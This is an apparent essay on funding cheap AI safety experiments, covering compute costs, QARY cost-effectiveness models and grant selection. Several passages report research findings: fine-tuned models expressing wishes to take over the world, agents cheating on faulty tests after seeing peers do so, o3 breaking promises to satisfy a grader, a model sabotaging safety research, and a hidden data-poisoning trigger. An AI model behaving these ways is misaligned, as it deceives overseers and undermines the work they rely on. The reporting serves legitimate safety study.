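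In the remaining design, researchers study a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes and generates text. They look for a pattern that goes with a trait such as dishonesty, then add or remove the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is called steering, and outsiders can do it only with open-weight models.

Safety experiments can be very cheap. For *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), the internal diagnostics took about two hours on one chip. Searching through many candidate patterns takes longer. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), testing one pattern at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three to five hours on one with 27 billion. A hundred such tests would cost roughly $230 to $510 on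 the smaller models and $1,000 to $1,700 on the larger one. These estimates are probably a bit high, because they use H100 prices and the researchers had older chips.

Published costs often leave out runs that produced no useful result. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), preliminary and unreported runs for the original experiments used about as much compute as the main ones. The share was larger for one experiment on the visual cortex in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), in which AI agents did much of the research. The final search cost $539 and the earlier exploration about $4,500. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, suggests budgeting 5 to 20 times the cost of a single pass through the data. Even at 20 times, its sixty fine-tuning runs would cost no more than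 about $5,100.

Costs rise quickly with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from a score. The haggling study spent around $2,000 on commercial models and also used about 3,000 hours on high-end chips, mostly for this kind of training. At the median H100 rate, those hours would cost another $10,000. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) used about 2,050 chip-hours on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and its authors thought larger models would need "industrial-scale resources".

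Many safety experiments cost under $5,000 to run, and a small grant can cover even fairly ambitious ones, though a low cost doesn't make an experiment worth running.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known cheap finding in recent safety research is probably *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write code with security holes without telling the user. When asked about unrelated things, the model sometimes said it wanted to take over the world or was willing to kill people, though the training data contained nothing of the kind.

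Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the training set had 6,000 examples and describes a control in which Betley's team presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the model must have been picking up something about the intent behind the code.

This is useful to know because companies fine-tune models all the time. An equivalent run on a small open-weight model costs only a few dollars.

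Staffing the emergent misalignment research cost more than running its experiments. MATS's *Owain Evans* describes Evans as running an independent safety nonprofit in Berkeley, but this is a funded research group, not one person working from home on a small grant. Open Philanthropy listed a $1.17 million grant for the new group, and Good Ventures later listed what seems to be the same grant at $1.65 million. Another grant, of $396,000, paid for Daniel Tan and collaborators to extend the emergent misalignment paper. That would cover about four person-years at $100,000 each, or rent one H100 for thirteen years. The grant record has no public breakdown, but presumably most of the money went on people.

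Later in 2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, made the effect much easier to study. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately make misbehave, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner's team supplied five training sets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Turner's team also showed the effect with the smallest possible kind of LoRA adapter. Rao's team reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model.

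Once the data and trained models were public, others could build on them, paying only for compute. The clearest example of an independent researcher doing this is Nadaf, whose paper lists no institution. Nadaf ran identical text through the same 14-billion-parameter model twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless, then after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a pattern for "who is speaking". Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the pattern throughout training, the figure fell to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size did almost nothing. Adding the pattern to an untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

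That is an impressive result for one person and one medium-sized model. But Nadaf points out that the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on. The intervention may have removed its ability to play a bad character at all, which would be much less useful.

In the more recent *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists kept answering in English. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

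Adding clean data had made the contaminated data take effect. Clarke's team thinks this is because the clean lists let the model learn that the German goes with Michael and not with number lists in general. They got a similar result with examples of cheating. After training on a mixture, misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model was given the instruction that had accompanied the cheating. A company that checks each batch of training data separately could miss this kind of problem.

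The whole study ran on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models generated much of the data. The researchers came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Truthful AI, MATS and several universities, so again this was not a group of independent researchers.

### Experiments that cheap compute can't buy

Some research questions require access that money can't buy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training teaches a model to please whatever is grading it, at the expense of what its developers want. They made two copies of one model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and the other described a grader that rewarded honesty. They then gave both copies a task that required breaking a promise to finish.

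A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task done, and 9% if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model became much more sensitive to what the grader wanted as training went on.

To find this out, the researchers needed saved copies of o3 from the middle of training, before any safety training. They had them because they came from Apollo Research and OpenAI. The copies were not for sale, and even OpenAI's safety fellows don't get that kind of access. The team also used the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and found that training it to cheat raised its sensitivity to the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. An outsider with enough compute could run that second experiment.

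Running an experiment with a very large number of agents is less of an obstacle than it sounds. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 20,111 AI agents to study whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose teammates' record showed honest work.

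Vaid gives no cost, but we can make a rough guess from *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI scientists. In that benchmark, a session with GPT-5.6 Sol used about 443,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, and cost $2.02. Twenty thousand sessions like that would cost about $41,000, or about $1,000 with GPT-6 Luna. Vaid ran four-fifths of the agents on an earlier Luna model, so the real bill was probably much closer to the lower figure, unless the coding tasks used a lot more tokens. Either amount would be a small grant, although Vaid works at Harvard Business School and may not have needed one.

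### Are the cheap successes typical?

One objection is that people remember emergent misalignment because it worked. For every cheap experiment that became famous, dozens may have found nothing, and a funder has to pay for those too.

The same thing can happen within a single paper. The figure usually quoted for emergent misalignment is a 20% rate of misaligned answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

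Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. So the effect is real, though smaller than the headline figure. They also tried 12 open-weight models, and only two showed the effect consistently. In most cases where misalignment appeared, it appeared late in training, and they could avoid it by stopping early while losing little of the skill they were trying to teach.

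Some of the follow-up work has held up less well. Rao's team first found that they could repair a misaligned model with just 40 good examples, and that it then resisted attempts to make it misaligned again. But their good examples were much longer than their bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of this resistance went away.

Replication has therefore confirmed the original finding but narrowed it, and at least one apparently easy fix turned out to be partly an artifact of the data. That is a reason to discount any single cheap result, but it also favours cheap experiments, because other people can afford to check them. Rao's team found the problem with text length using one model and a few thousand pairs of answers, whereas hardly anyone could check the o3 result.

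None of this shows how many cheap projects fail. That would require the results of whole sets of grants, including the ones nobody wrote up.

### From small models to frontier models

The other worry is that cheap experiments mostly use small models, while the danger comes from the most capable ones, called frontier models. The evidence on whether results from small models apply to frontier models is mixed.

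Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment was stronger in larger models. The two open-weight models with a consistent effect had 235 and 671 billion parameters, and the smallest models showed almost no effect. Someone who could only afford an 8-billion-parameter model might have trained it on insecure code, seen no effect and given up, without learning that the same training can misalign larger models.

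But that depends a lot on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned by their measure, including the small ones. Some of this may be the models repeating what they learned, since the test also asked about harm and safety. Llama-3.3-70B, which showed no consistent effect from insecure code, gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

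Size may not be the right explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein compared only 13 models, and a few very large ones drove the trend. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found that the two newest, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, were the least susceptible. Several of the more susceptible models were smaller.

Small models can also fail to reproduce the most important part of a result. The original finding was striking because the security-course version of the code did little harm. In Nadaf's own training runs on the 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the security-course version 4.5–8.0%, so the difference was, if anything, reversed. Nadaf found the expected pattern only in a more sensitive measure, based on how likely the model was to give certain answers.

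Some evidence from company models suggests that the general worry is justified. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans discusses a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. It became misaligned more broadly, and when researchers used it to help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. But frontier models differ. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

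A small model is good for showing that something can happen and for working out how, but much worse for estimating how often it will happen in a frontier model or whether a fix will work there. Researchers can sometimes answer those questions cheaply by testing a commercial model directly, as Vaid did, but not if the experiment involves changing how the model is trained. Schreiber and Goldstein note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model, with no copies from earlier in training, and that Anthropic and Google offered no such service for their models.

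### The cost of the researcher

Low compute costs make failed projects look cheaper than they are. Suppose each project needs $500 of compute and one in twenty produces a finding worth having. Compute then costs $10,000 per success. But if each project also takes three months of someone's time, which costs $25,000, the total rises to $510,000 per success.

Which of the two figures matters depends on who is paying the researcher. A funder who gives $500 of compute to a doctoral student with a salary and a free summer may get an entire experiment for it. The student could have spent the time on something else, but the funder doesn't have to pay for it. If the researcher has no income, the $500 isn't enough to run the experiment until somebody provides another $25,000. Infrastructure grants are therefore likely to produce the most research per dollar when they go to people who already have an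 income and lack only the means to run the experiment.

As AI agents do more of the coding and testing, some research spending may shift from salaries to model access, which an infrastructure grant can pay for. In the brain-modelling study mentioned above, agents cost about $17,500 in total at list prices. In one part of the study, 34 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $449, or about $13 each, for work that might otherwise have taken a person's time. People still had to decide what to look for and judge whether the results made sense.

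## Estimating what a small grant is worth

A funder choosing between $3,000 of compute for one researcher and a week and a half of another's salary needs a common unit to compare them. The most detailed attempt to provide one is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), which measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. The Center wanted to choose among its own events, prizes and courses, so it didn't model compute grants, but a funder can apply the same method to them.

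### The quality-adjusted research year

One QARY is a year of full-time work (2,000 hours) by an average machine learning research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. The definition assumes the work happens now, because later research counts for less.

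Other kinds of work convert into this unit through weights, which are really exchange rates. If you would give up ten hours of a scientist's time to get one hour of a professor's, the professor has a weight of 10. To find how many QARYs a person will produce, you multiply the weights together and add up the result over sixty years:

QARYs per person = *e* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) × *s*(*t*) d*t*

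- *e* is scientist-equivalence: 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a doctoral student.
- *a* is ability, compared with the average machine learning researcher.
- *h*(*t*) is the share of a full working year that the person spends on research, *t* years from now.
- *r*(*t*) is the relevance of their topic, compared with adversarial robustness.
- *p*(*t*) is their productivity, compared with their own peak.
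- *d*(*t*) is the time discount, or how much research done in year *t* is worth compared with the same research today.
- *s*(*t*) is the probability that they are still working in AI.

A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs its participants produce with it, minus the number they would have produced without it. Its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

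The Center for AI Safety starts with a simplified example. A $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers who would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety, and each of them moves 1% of their research to adversarial robustness for the next sixty years. Every other factor is 1. Each researcher then produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The reduction in the chance of a catastrophe is closer to what funders care about than QARYs are, but the Center for AI Safety thought estimating it would require strong assumptions about how research turns into safety. By contrast, anyone can check how many people a programme reached and what they worked on afterwards. A QARY measures labour rather than findings, so a year in which a scientist discovers emergent misalignment counts the same as a year in which an equally able scientist, on an equally relevant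 topic, discovers nothing. The unit also gives no value to lobbyists' and politicians' work, so it can't be used to decide whether a donor should give to research or to a campaign.

### A social, a workshop and a scientist

The table gives the main results. The social, the workshop and the prize all took place at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The prize went to teams that were good at detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and activated by a particular trigger.

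| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

At these rates, a party at a conference buys a year of a scientist's safety research for about $34.

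The Center for AI Safety counts the scientist's single year of work as 84 years. It assumed that the funder had found someone ten times as able as the average researcher, and that the money moved this person from irrelevant work to trojans, which it rated as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two factors gives 100. Discounting takes off about a tenth, because the average hour of the coming year is six months away, and productivity slightly below the peak brings the total down to 84. If the scientist has only average ability, the same $500,000 buys 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million.

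The doctoral student has the same two factors of 10, but counts as a tenth of a scientist and works at about half of peak productivity. Over five years, this gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 25 QARYs, which discounting and some smaller corrections reduce to 8.7.

These two rows are the model's closest equivalents to a stipend for an independent researcher. If a researcher on $100,000 a year were as good as the $500,000 scientist, the stipend would score 840 per $1 million, more than twice the prize's score. If the researcher were of average ability, it would score 84. So the choice of researcher matters more than the salary, at least within the range that funders pay.

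### Discounting the future

The Center for AI Safety built its model in stages, and its estimates for the events were much higher before the last stage. The workshop's estimate started at 3,100 QARYs per $1 million, with each participant counted the same as in the simple example. Weighting participants by job raised it to 6,500, because many of them were professors. More generous assumptions about how far people would change their research raised it to 47,000. The last stage added discounting, changes in productivity over a career and the chance of leaving AI, which together cut it to 3,300. The estimates for the social and the prize also fell about 14-fold at this stage.

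Most of the cut comes from the 20% annual discount rate. At that rate, the simple example's 60 QARYs, spread evenly over sixty years, are worth only about 4.5 QARYs of work done today, and nine-tenths of that value comes from the first ten years.

The last stage, discounting, hardly changes the estimate for the funded scientist, whose work is over within a year. Before discounting, the workshop looked more than 200 times as cost-effective as funding the scientist. Afterwards it looked about 20 times as cost-effective, because much of the original gap came from research that conference-goers might do in the 2040s or later.

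The argument for 20% is that research fields often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher has more influence than a late one. If interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more people. The Center for AI Safety thought even 30% was plausible, and that expecting very powerful AI sooner would be a reason to use a higher figure.

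Others think the most useful safety work needs better models and concepts than anyone has yet. Someone who thinks research gets 20% *more* valuable each year would trade a year of research today for 0.23 of a year eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. Under the standard assumption, a year of research today is worth six at that point.

That disagreement matters a lot for small grants. A researcher who gets compute this month may have a result by spring, while the benefits of an undergraduate stipend mostly come years later, once the student is a researcher. A high discount rate therefore favours compute. AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, which strengthens the case for a high rate, although someone who favours a low rate could reply that researchers now have far better models to study.

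### Why cheap events score so well

The main reason is the cost per person, which was about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize, compared with $250,000 or more for the student and the scientist. Each event needs to change a participant's research only very slightly. For the prize, the assumed average relevance of a contestant's long-term research rose from 5.05 to 5.15. Such small changes, across many people and many years, can add up to more than one person's full-time work.

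But a funder can't spend $1 million on conference socials at that rate, because it would pay for about 190 of them and NeurIPS takes place once a year. Spending more on food and a bigger room wouldn't attract many more of the right people. The Center for AI Safety recognised this and concluded that a funder with a sizeable budget should run several programmes at once, even though one scored far higher than the others.

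Its figures for a cheaper workshop show how quickly returns can fall. The actual workshop cost $110,000 and produced an estimated 360 QARYs. With $75,000 less prize money, it would have produced an estimated 250. The first $35,000 therefore produced about 7,000 QARYs per $1 million, and the last $75,000 about 1,500. A donor asked to top up such a programme should use the 1,500 figure rather than the published average of 3,300, which covers the whole budget.

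In the same way, a fund's first twenty compute grants say little about its next two hundred.

### Objections to the inputs

Readers objected mostly to the model's inputs. One reader went through the published code for the social and found that it produced about half a QARY per attendee. The Center for AI Safety had counted anyone who stayed for roughly five minutes or more as an attendee. By this estimate, the average attendee added the equivalent of six months of a scientist's full-time safety research. The reader found this surprising but acknowledged that the staff might know of an especially valuable collaboration that began at the social.

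An average of half a QARY is hard to defend. It might be right if one or two professors moved their whole laboratories into safety, but then the estimate depends on those one or two people, not on the other three hundred guests.

Other readers asked where the figures for changes in participants' research came from. The staff had asked people with experience of each programme what participants worked on before and after it, and then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. One reader replied that this might be a reasonable way to turn intuitions into decisions, but wasn't obviously useful to anyone else. The staff had already said the method wasn't robust. They recommended comparing participants' publications before and after a programme with those of similar people who didn't take part.

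The relevance weights are even less reliable. According to the Center for AI Safety, two plausible views of which topics matter could change the final result by a factor of more than a thousand. Its example is a hypothetical prize much like the one for trojan detection, but for making AI systems averse to gaining power, a topic it rated at 100 instead of 10. This prize scored 9,900 per $1 million, compared with 390 for the real one. Its budget was slightly smaller, but nearly all of the difference comes from the opinion that its topic is ten times as relevant.

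The weights for different jobs also affect independent researchers. An engineer counts as a tenth of a scientist, and some applicants for small grants are software engineers trying to move into research. This weight makes them look like a poor investment before anyone has read their work. It may also be out of date, because AI agents now write much of the code, so a person with good ideas and ordinary research training can run many more experiments.

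### A worked example for compute

The formula has no term for equipment. A compute grant belongs under productivity because it lets someone who is already working get more done, without adding a researcher or changing the topic. The following example uses invented numbers.

A researcher has a stipend of $100,000 for a year, and a funder is considering giving them $3,000 of compute. The compute costs 3% as much as the stipend, so it has to raise the year's output by 3% to be as good a use of money. That is equivalent to 60 hours of work in a 2,000-hour year, or a week and a half.

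This comparison avoids the worst problems with QARYs. The same person does the work in both cases, usually on the same topic, so their ability and the topic's relevance cancel out. A funder who rates the relevance of trojan research at 10 and one who rates it at 0.1 should agree on the 3%.

If there is a 50% chance that the researcher would have found the compute anyway, perhaps from a university or a company's credit programme, the grant's expected gain halves. The compute then has to raise output by 6% for the grant to break even.

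Choosing the grant also costs money. If a funder spends five hours on each application, values an hour at $100 and accepts half of what it reads, each grant costs $1,000 to choose. The total cost is now $4,000, and the break-even gain rises to 8%, or four weeks of work. In general, a grant of *G* dollars that costs *E* dollars to evaluate, with a probability *c* that the compute would have arrived anyway, matches a stipend of *S* dollars when

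gain in output = (*G* + *E*) / (*S* × (1 − *c*))

With the numbers above, that is $4,000 / ($100,000 × 0.5) = 8%.

For a fair comparison, the same deductions have to apply to the stipend. The $1,000 evaluation cost hardly matters there, because it is only 1% of $100,000, but the chance that the work would have happened anyway can matter a lot. If there was also a 50% chance that another funder would have paid the stipend, its value per dollar halves too, and the compute needs a gain of only about 4%.

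The 8% figure seems realistic for someone doing experiments. At the median price, $3,000 rents a high-end chip for nearly 900 hours, and someone who would otherwise wait for a shared machine could easily lose four weeks. For a mathematician working on agent foundations, even 3% seems unlikely.

However, a researcher who expects $3,000 of compute to save four weeks of work could pay for it out of their stipend. Some will, because they care about the result or want it for their next job application. Others need the stipend for rent or feel it is meant for living expenses. For researchers on a comfortable stipend, then, the chance that the work would have gone ahead without a grant may be well above 50%. A compute grant is more likely to make a difference for an unpaid student, who has no stipend to draw on. A funder can learn something by asking applicants on stipends why they haven't already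 bought the compute.

Returns also fall as the grant grows. Suppose the first $1,000 of compute raises output by 6%, the second by 3% and the third by 1%. The table still assumes a 50% chance that the compute would have come from elsewhere and a $1,000 evaluation cost. The last column compares the grant with spending the same total on stipends, so a value above 1 means the grant is better.

| Compute grant | Gain in output | Gain due to the grant | Total cost | Value compared with stipend |
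|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6% | 3% | $2,000 | 1.5 |
| $2,000 | 9% | 4.5% | $3,000 | 1.5 |
| $3,000 | 10% | 5% | $4,000 | 1.25 |

The $3,000 grant still beats the stipend on average, but its last $1,000 adds only half a percentage point, while $1,000 of stipend would add a full point, so this funder should offer $2,000. It shouldn't go much lower, because the evaluation costs the same whatever the size of the grant. A $500 grant that produced a 4% gain would come out at about 1.3.

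The value of each extra dollar doesn't always fall smoothly as a grant grows. The Center for AI Safety lists threshold effects among the things that simple models leave out, and these are common when funding compute. If a reinforcement learning experiment costs $10,000, a grant of $3,000 may produce nothing, and the most valuable dollar is the one that brings the total to $10,000.

Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct. That is $20,000 for a $1 million grant but only $60 for a $3,000 grant, which covers 36 minutes of work at $100 an hour. Evaluators therefore have little financial reason to look closely at small requests, and any who spend five hours on one are mostly working for free.

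The cost of a grant also includes the donor's time. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka recommends that donors set aside about ten hours per round if they need to work out which evaluators to trust, and about fifty if they want to choose projects themselves. For someone giving away $50,000, fifty hours at $100 an hour would add 10% to the cost. This is a reason to make small grants through a fund. As EA Funds points out, a fund that already handles checks, payments and reports can add another grant fairly cheaply, while a donor acting alone has to pay nearly the full overhead each time.

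### Counting the same result several times

The calculation above estimates how much the compute *adds*. Funders are often tempted by the simpler approach of dividing a finished paper's value by the size of their grant.

Suppose the researcher with the stipend and the $3,000 of compute writes a paper that safety funders would have paid $200,000 for. The paper also depended on a mentor who gave up some weekends and on free software that volunteers maintain. It wouldn't exist if any of these four contributions had been missing. The compute funder reports that $3,000 produced $200,000 of value, a 67-fold return. The stipend funder reports a twofold return. The mentor and the volunteers could each claim the whole paper as well, and the four claims would add up to $800,000.

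Each of them is being honest. If only the compute was missing, the last $3,000 did add $200,000 of value. But that 67-fold return is a poor forecast. A compute funder who relied on it would expect $1 million to produce 333 more papers, but those papers would also need 333 more researchers, with stipends of about $33 million in total, and many more weekends of mentors' time. The paper cost $103,000 in cash, so the return on all the money was just under twofold.

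This is probably the most common way to overestimate the value of infrastructure grants, and it is especially tempting because compute is often the last thing a project still needs.

One way to divide the credit is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley invented in the 1950s. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

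Two funders can be placed in only two orders. Suppose the stipend alone would have led to work worth 60 points, because the researcher could have done something useful without a GPU. Compute alone would have led to nothing, and the two together led to work worth 100 points.

If the stipend funder arrives first, it adds 60 points and the compute funder adds 40. If the compute funder arrives first, it adds nothing and the stipend funder adds 100. On average, the stipend funder gets (60 + 100) / 2 = 80 points and the compute funder gets (40 + 0) / 2 = 20. These shares are Shapley values, which always add up to the total value, in this case 100. If each funder instead claimed everything that would have been lost without it, they would claim 100 and 40 points, which together exceed the total value by 40.

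Even with the credit shared, the compute funder in this example gets 20 points for $3,000, about eight times as many points per dollar as the stipend funder. This is partly because the method doesn't account for what each contributor paid. If the researcher could have done nothing without compute, the two funders would get 50 points each, even though the stipend funder spent 33 times as much.

The shares also depend on how you count the contributors. Suppose the research would not have happened without both the full stipend and the compute. If two foundations each pay half of the stipend, instead of one paying all of it, the compute funder's share drops from a half to a third, though the research and the compute are the same.

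### When shared credit leads to worse decisions

Shapley values are good for dividing up credit afterwards, but they can be a poor guide to what to fund. Suppose a funder pays for compute that a university would certainly have provided otherwise. The funder's money changed nothing, but the Shapley calculation divides the credit for the compute equally between them because either could have provided it. A funder trying to maximize its credit might therefore pay for compute that researchers were going to get for free.

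Counterfactual impact can also mislead when several funders are deciding at the same time. Suppose two funders have $50,000 each. They can pay for a joint project worth 15 points that needs all $100,000, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. The joint project would fail without either funder's money, so each counts its impact there as 15 and chooses it over the separate project. Together they get 15 points when they could have had 20. Shapley values would divide the credit for the joint project, giving each funder only 7.5 points, so each would choose its separate project.

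But if the other funder has already paid its half and can't get it back, joining is the right choice, because the remaining $50,000 adds 15 points, compared with only 10 from the alternative.

So a funder deciding about a single researcher whose stipend is already settled should use counterfactual impact, because the compute adds 40 points regardless of who gets the credit. Over several years, the stipend is less certain. A stipend fund that knows somebody else will pay for compute may stop including it in its own grants, and a compute fund that relies on other people's stipends will have nobody to support if those stipends end. The funders' decisions then affect each other, even if the funders don't realise it.

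The two funders can address this by talking to each other. If they want the same things, they can pick the combination of grants that does the most good, without a formula for dividing credit. Cost-splitting on Lightcone Commons makes this easier. If a researcher applies there for the stipend and the compute together, every dollar buys the same share of the project, so a funder who gives $3,000 can't claim credit for the whole paper.

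### Whether explicit estimates help

Funders disagree about how much of this arithmetic to do. The Long-Term Future Fund did fairly little of it. In 2023 one of its managers guessed that they made explicit estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had made rough estimates for whole categories, such as independent researchers and websites, and relied mostly on rules of thumb for each application.

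A third manager usually compared each application with an imaginary grant that was only just worth making. If the real grant cost one and a half times as much, the manager would ask whether two grants like it were better than three of the imaginary kind. This method accounts for cost without putting a number on any grant's value. It depends on having a good sense of what a borderline grant looks like, which comes from reading a lot of applications.

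The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more formal method. Its recommenders specify a marginal utility function for each application, a curve that shows how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The method therefore accounts directly for falling returns. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, this system, which Lightcone Commons also uses, has distributed more than $100 million. The software ensures that spending follows from the curves, but the curves are still judgements and may be inaccurate.

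The AI Safety Research Fund, a small nonprofit that planned to make its first grants in October 2025, rejects cost-effectiveness estimates. It calls the mathematics "often meaningless" and thinks people mostly use it to justify intuitions they already had. Instead, it wants to act like an investor in start-ups, backing a wide range of risky projects and helping them with contacts, publicity and further money. It would judge the whole portfolio by how much research gets done, how many other researchers build on it and what new insights it produces.

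The estimate of half a QARY per guest at the social is a good example of what the fund means. The criticism is strongest for hits-based giving, the approach EA Funds takes to early-stage projects. If a $25,000 grant has a 1% chance of producing something worth $5 million, it is worth $50,000 on average and the funder should make it. If the chance is 0.3%, it is worth $15,000 and the funder shouldn't. Nobody can tell 1% from 0.3% by reading an application, so whoever picks the probability has effectively already decided whether to make the grant.

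But a fund that invests in a portfolio still has to decide whether its next $20,000 should go to one person's stipend or to compute for seven people, and it will make some guess about which does more good. If the guess isn't written down, nobody else can find the mistake in it. The reader could question the estimate for the social only because the Center for AI Safety had published its code. Anyone who thinks 0.05 is more accurate than 0.5 can change the number and see that the estimate for the social drops to about 2,900 per $1 million, slightly below the workshop's.

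The Center for AI Safety similarly argues that explicit models help organisations find out what they disagree about. Two funders who argue about whether to support students or working researchers may discover that they agree about the people and disagree only about the discount rate. The Center also warns against taking the results too literally, and says the models should support decisions without determining them.

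The case for estimating a grant's value numerically is stronger for compute grants than for most other small grants. An applicant can usually say what an experiment costs, how long it would take without the money and what else they have tried, which are most of the inputs to the estimate. Someone founding a new organisation can't give answers nearly as definite.

Even so, three hours spent on an estimate at $100 an hour costs a tenth of a $3,000 grant. It makes more sense to do the calculation once for a typical applicant, as the Long-Term Future Fund's manager did for whole categories, and then check whether each new applicant differs in a way that matters. With the invented numbers above, the funder would look for people to whom $3,000 of compute is worth at least four weeks of work.

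## How funders choose among low-cost projects

Small grants are cost-effective only if funders can pick good ones without spending much on selection. The Long-Term Future Fund is a good first example because it published more about its choices than most funders do.

### Scores and bars at the LTFF

In 2023, each application to the LTFF went to one of its managers, called the principal investigator. This person weighed the likely benefits, the possible harms and the cost, and gave the application a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above its threshold.

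The average score an application needed for funding changed with the fund's finances. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and by August 2023 it was 2.9, because donations had fallen while the fund was receiving more and better applications. An application averaging 2.6 would have been funded in June 2023 but not in August.

Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600. To show donors what additional money would fund, the managers Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. They then combined details from real applications into fictional projects and listed them in a table by budget. Each row describes a project that the fund might support with that budget, but probably not with the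 budget in the row above.

| Budget for six months | Bar | Fictional grant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | – | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways that advanced models fail | $55,000 |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety | $7,500 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
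| $7.5 million | 2.0 | Extra human evaluations for studies comparing ways to fine-tune language models | $11,000 |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | A trip to present an alignment paper that the managers didn't think was very useful | $2,000 |

With the funding bar at 2.9, the marginal grant was somewhere in the $5 million row. The projects in that row are respectable, and a donor who gave to the LTFF that summer was probably funding a project like the master's graduate's.

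A low price didn't put a project near the top of the managers' list. The human evaluations are the only item on the full list that is purely for an experiment's running costs, and the fund would have rejected them at any time after November 2022. One fictional example doesn't prove much, but the managers evidently didn't assume that a cheap addition to an existing study was good value.

The scores can't show whether small grants achieve more per dollar than large ones. Managers used them mainly to judge whether an application would meet the funding threshold, and scored carefully only when an application was close to it. A project with a score of 4.5 wasn't reliably better than one with a 3.5.

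Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university with a plan for independent research. A fairly prominent mentor may be excited about the project, but the fund's managers aren't. More evidence of commitment or talent, or a longer track record, would help such an application, while signs of dishonesty or recklessness would hurt it. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have scored just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so whether many newcomers got funded depended on when they applied.

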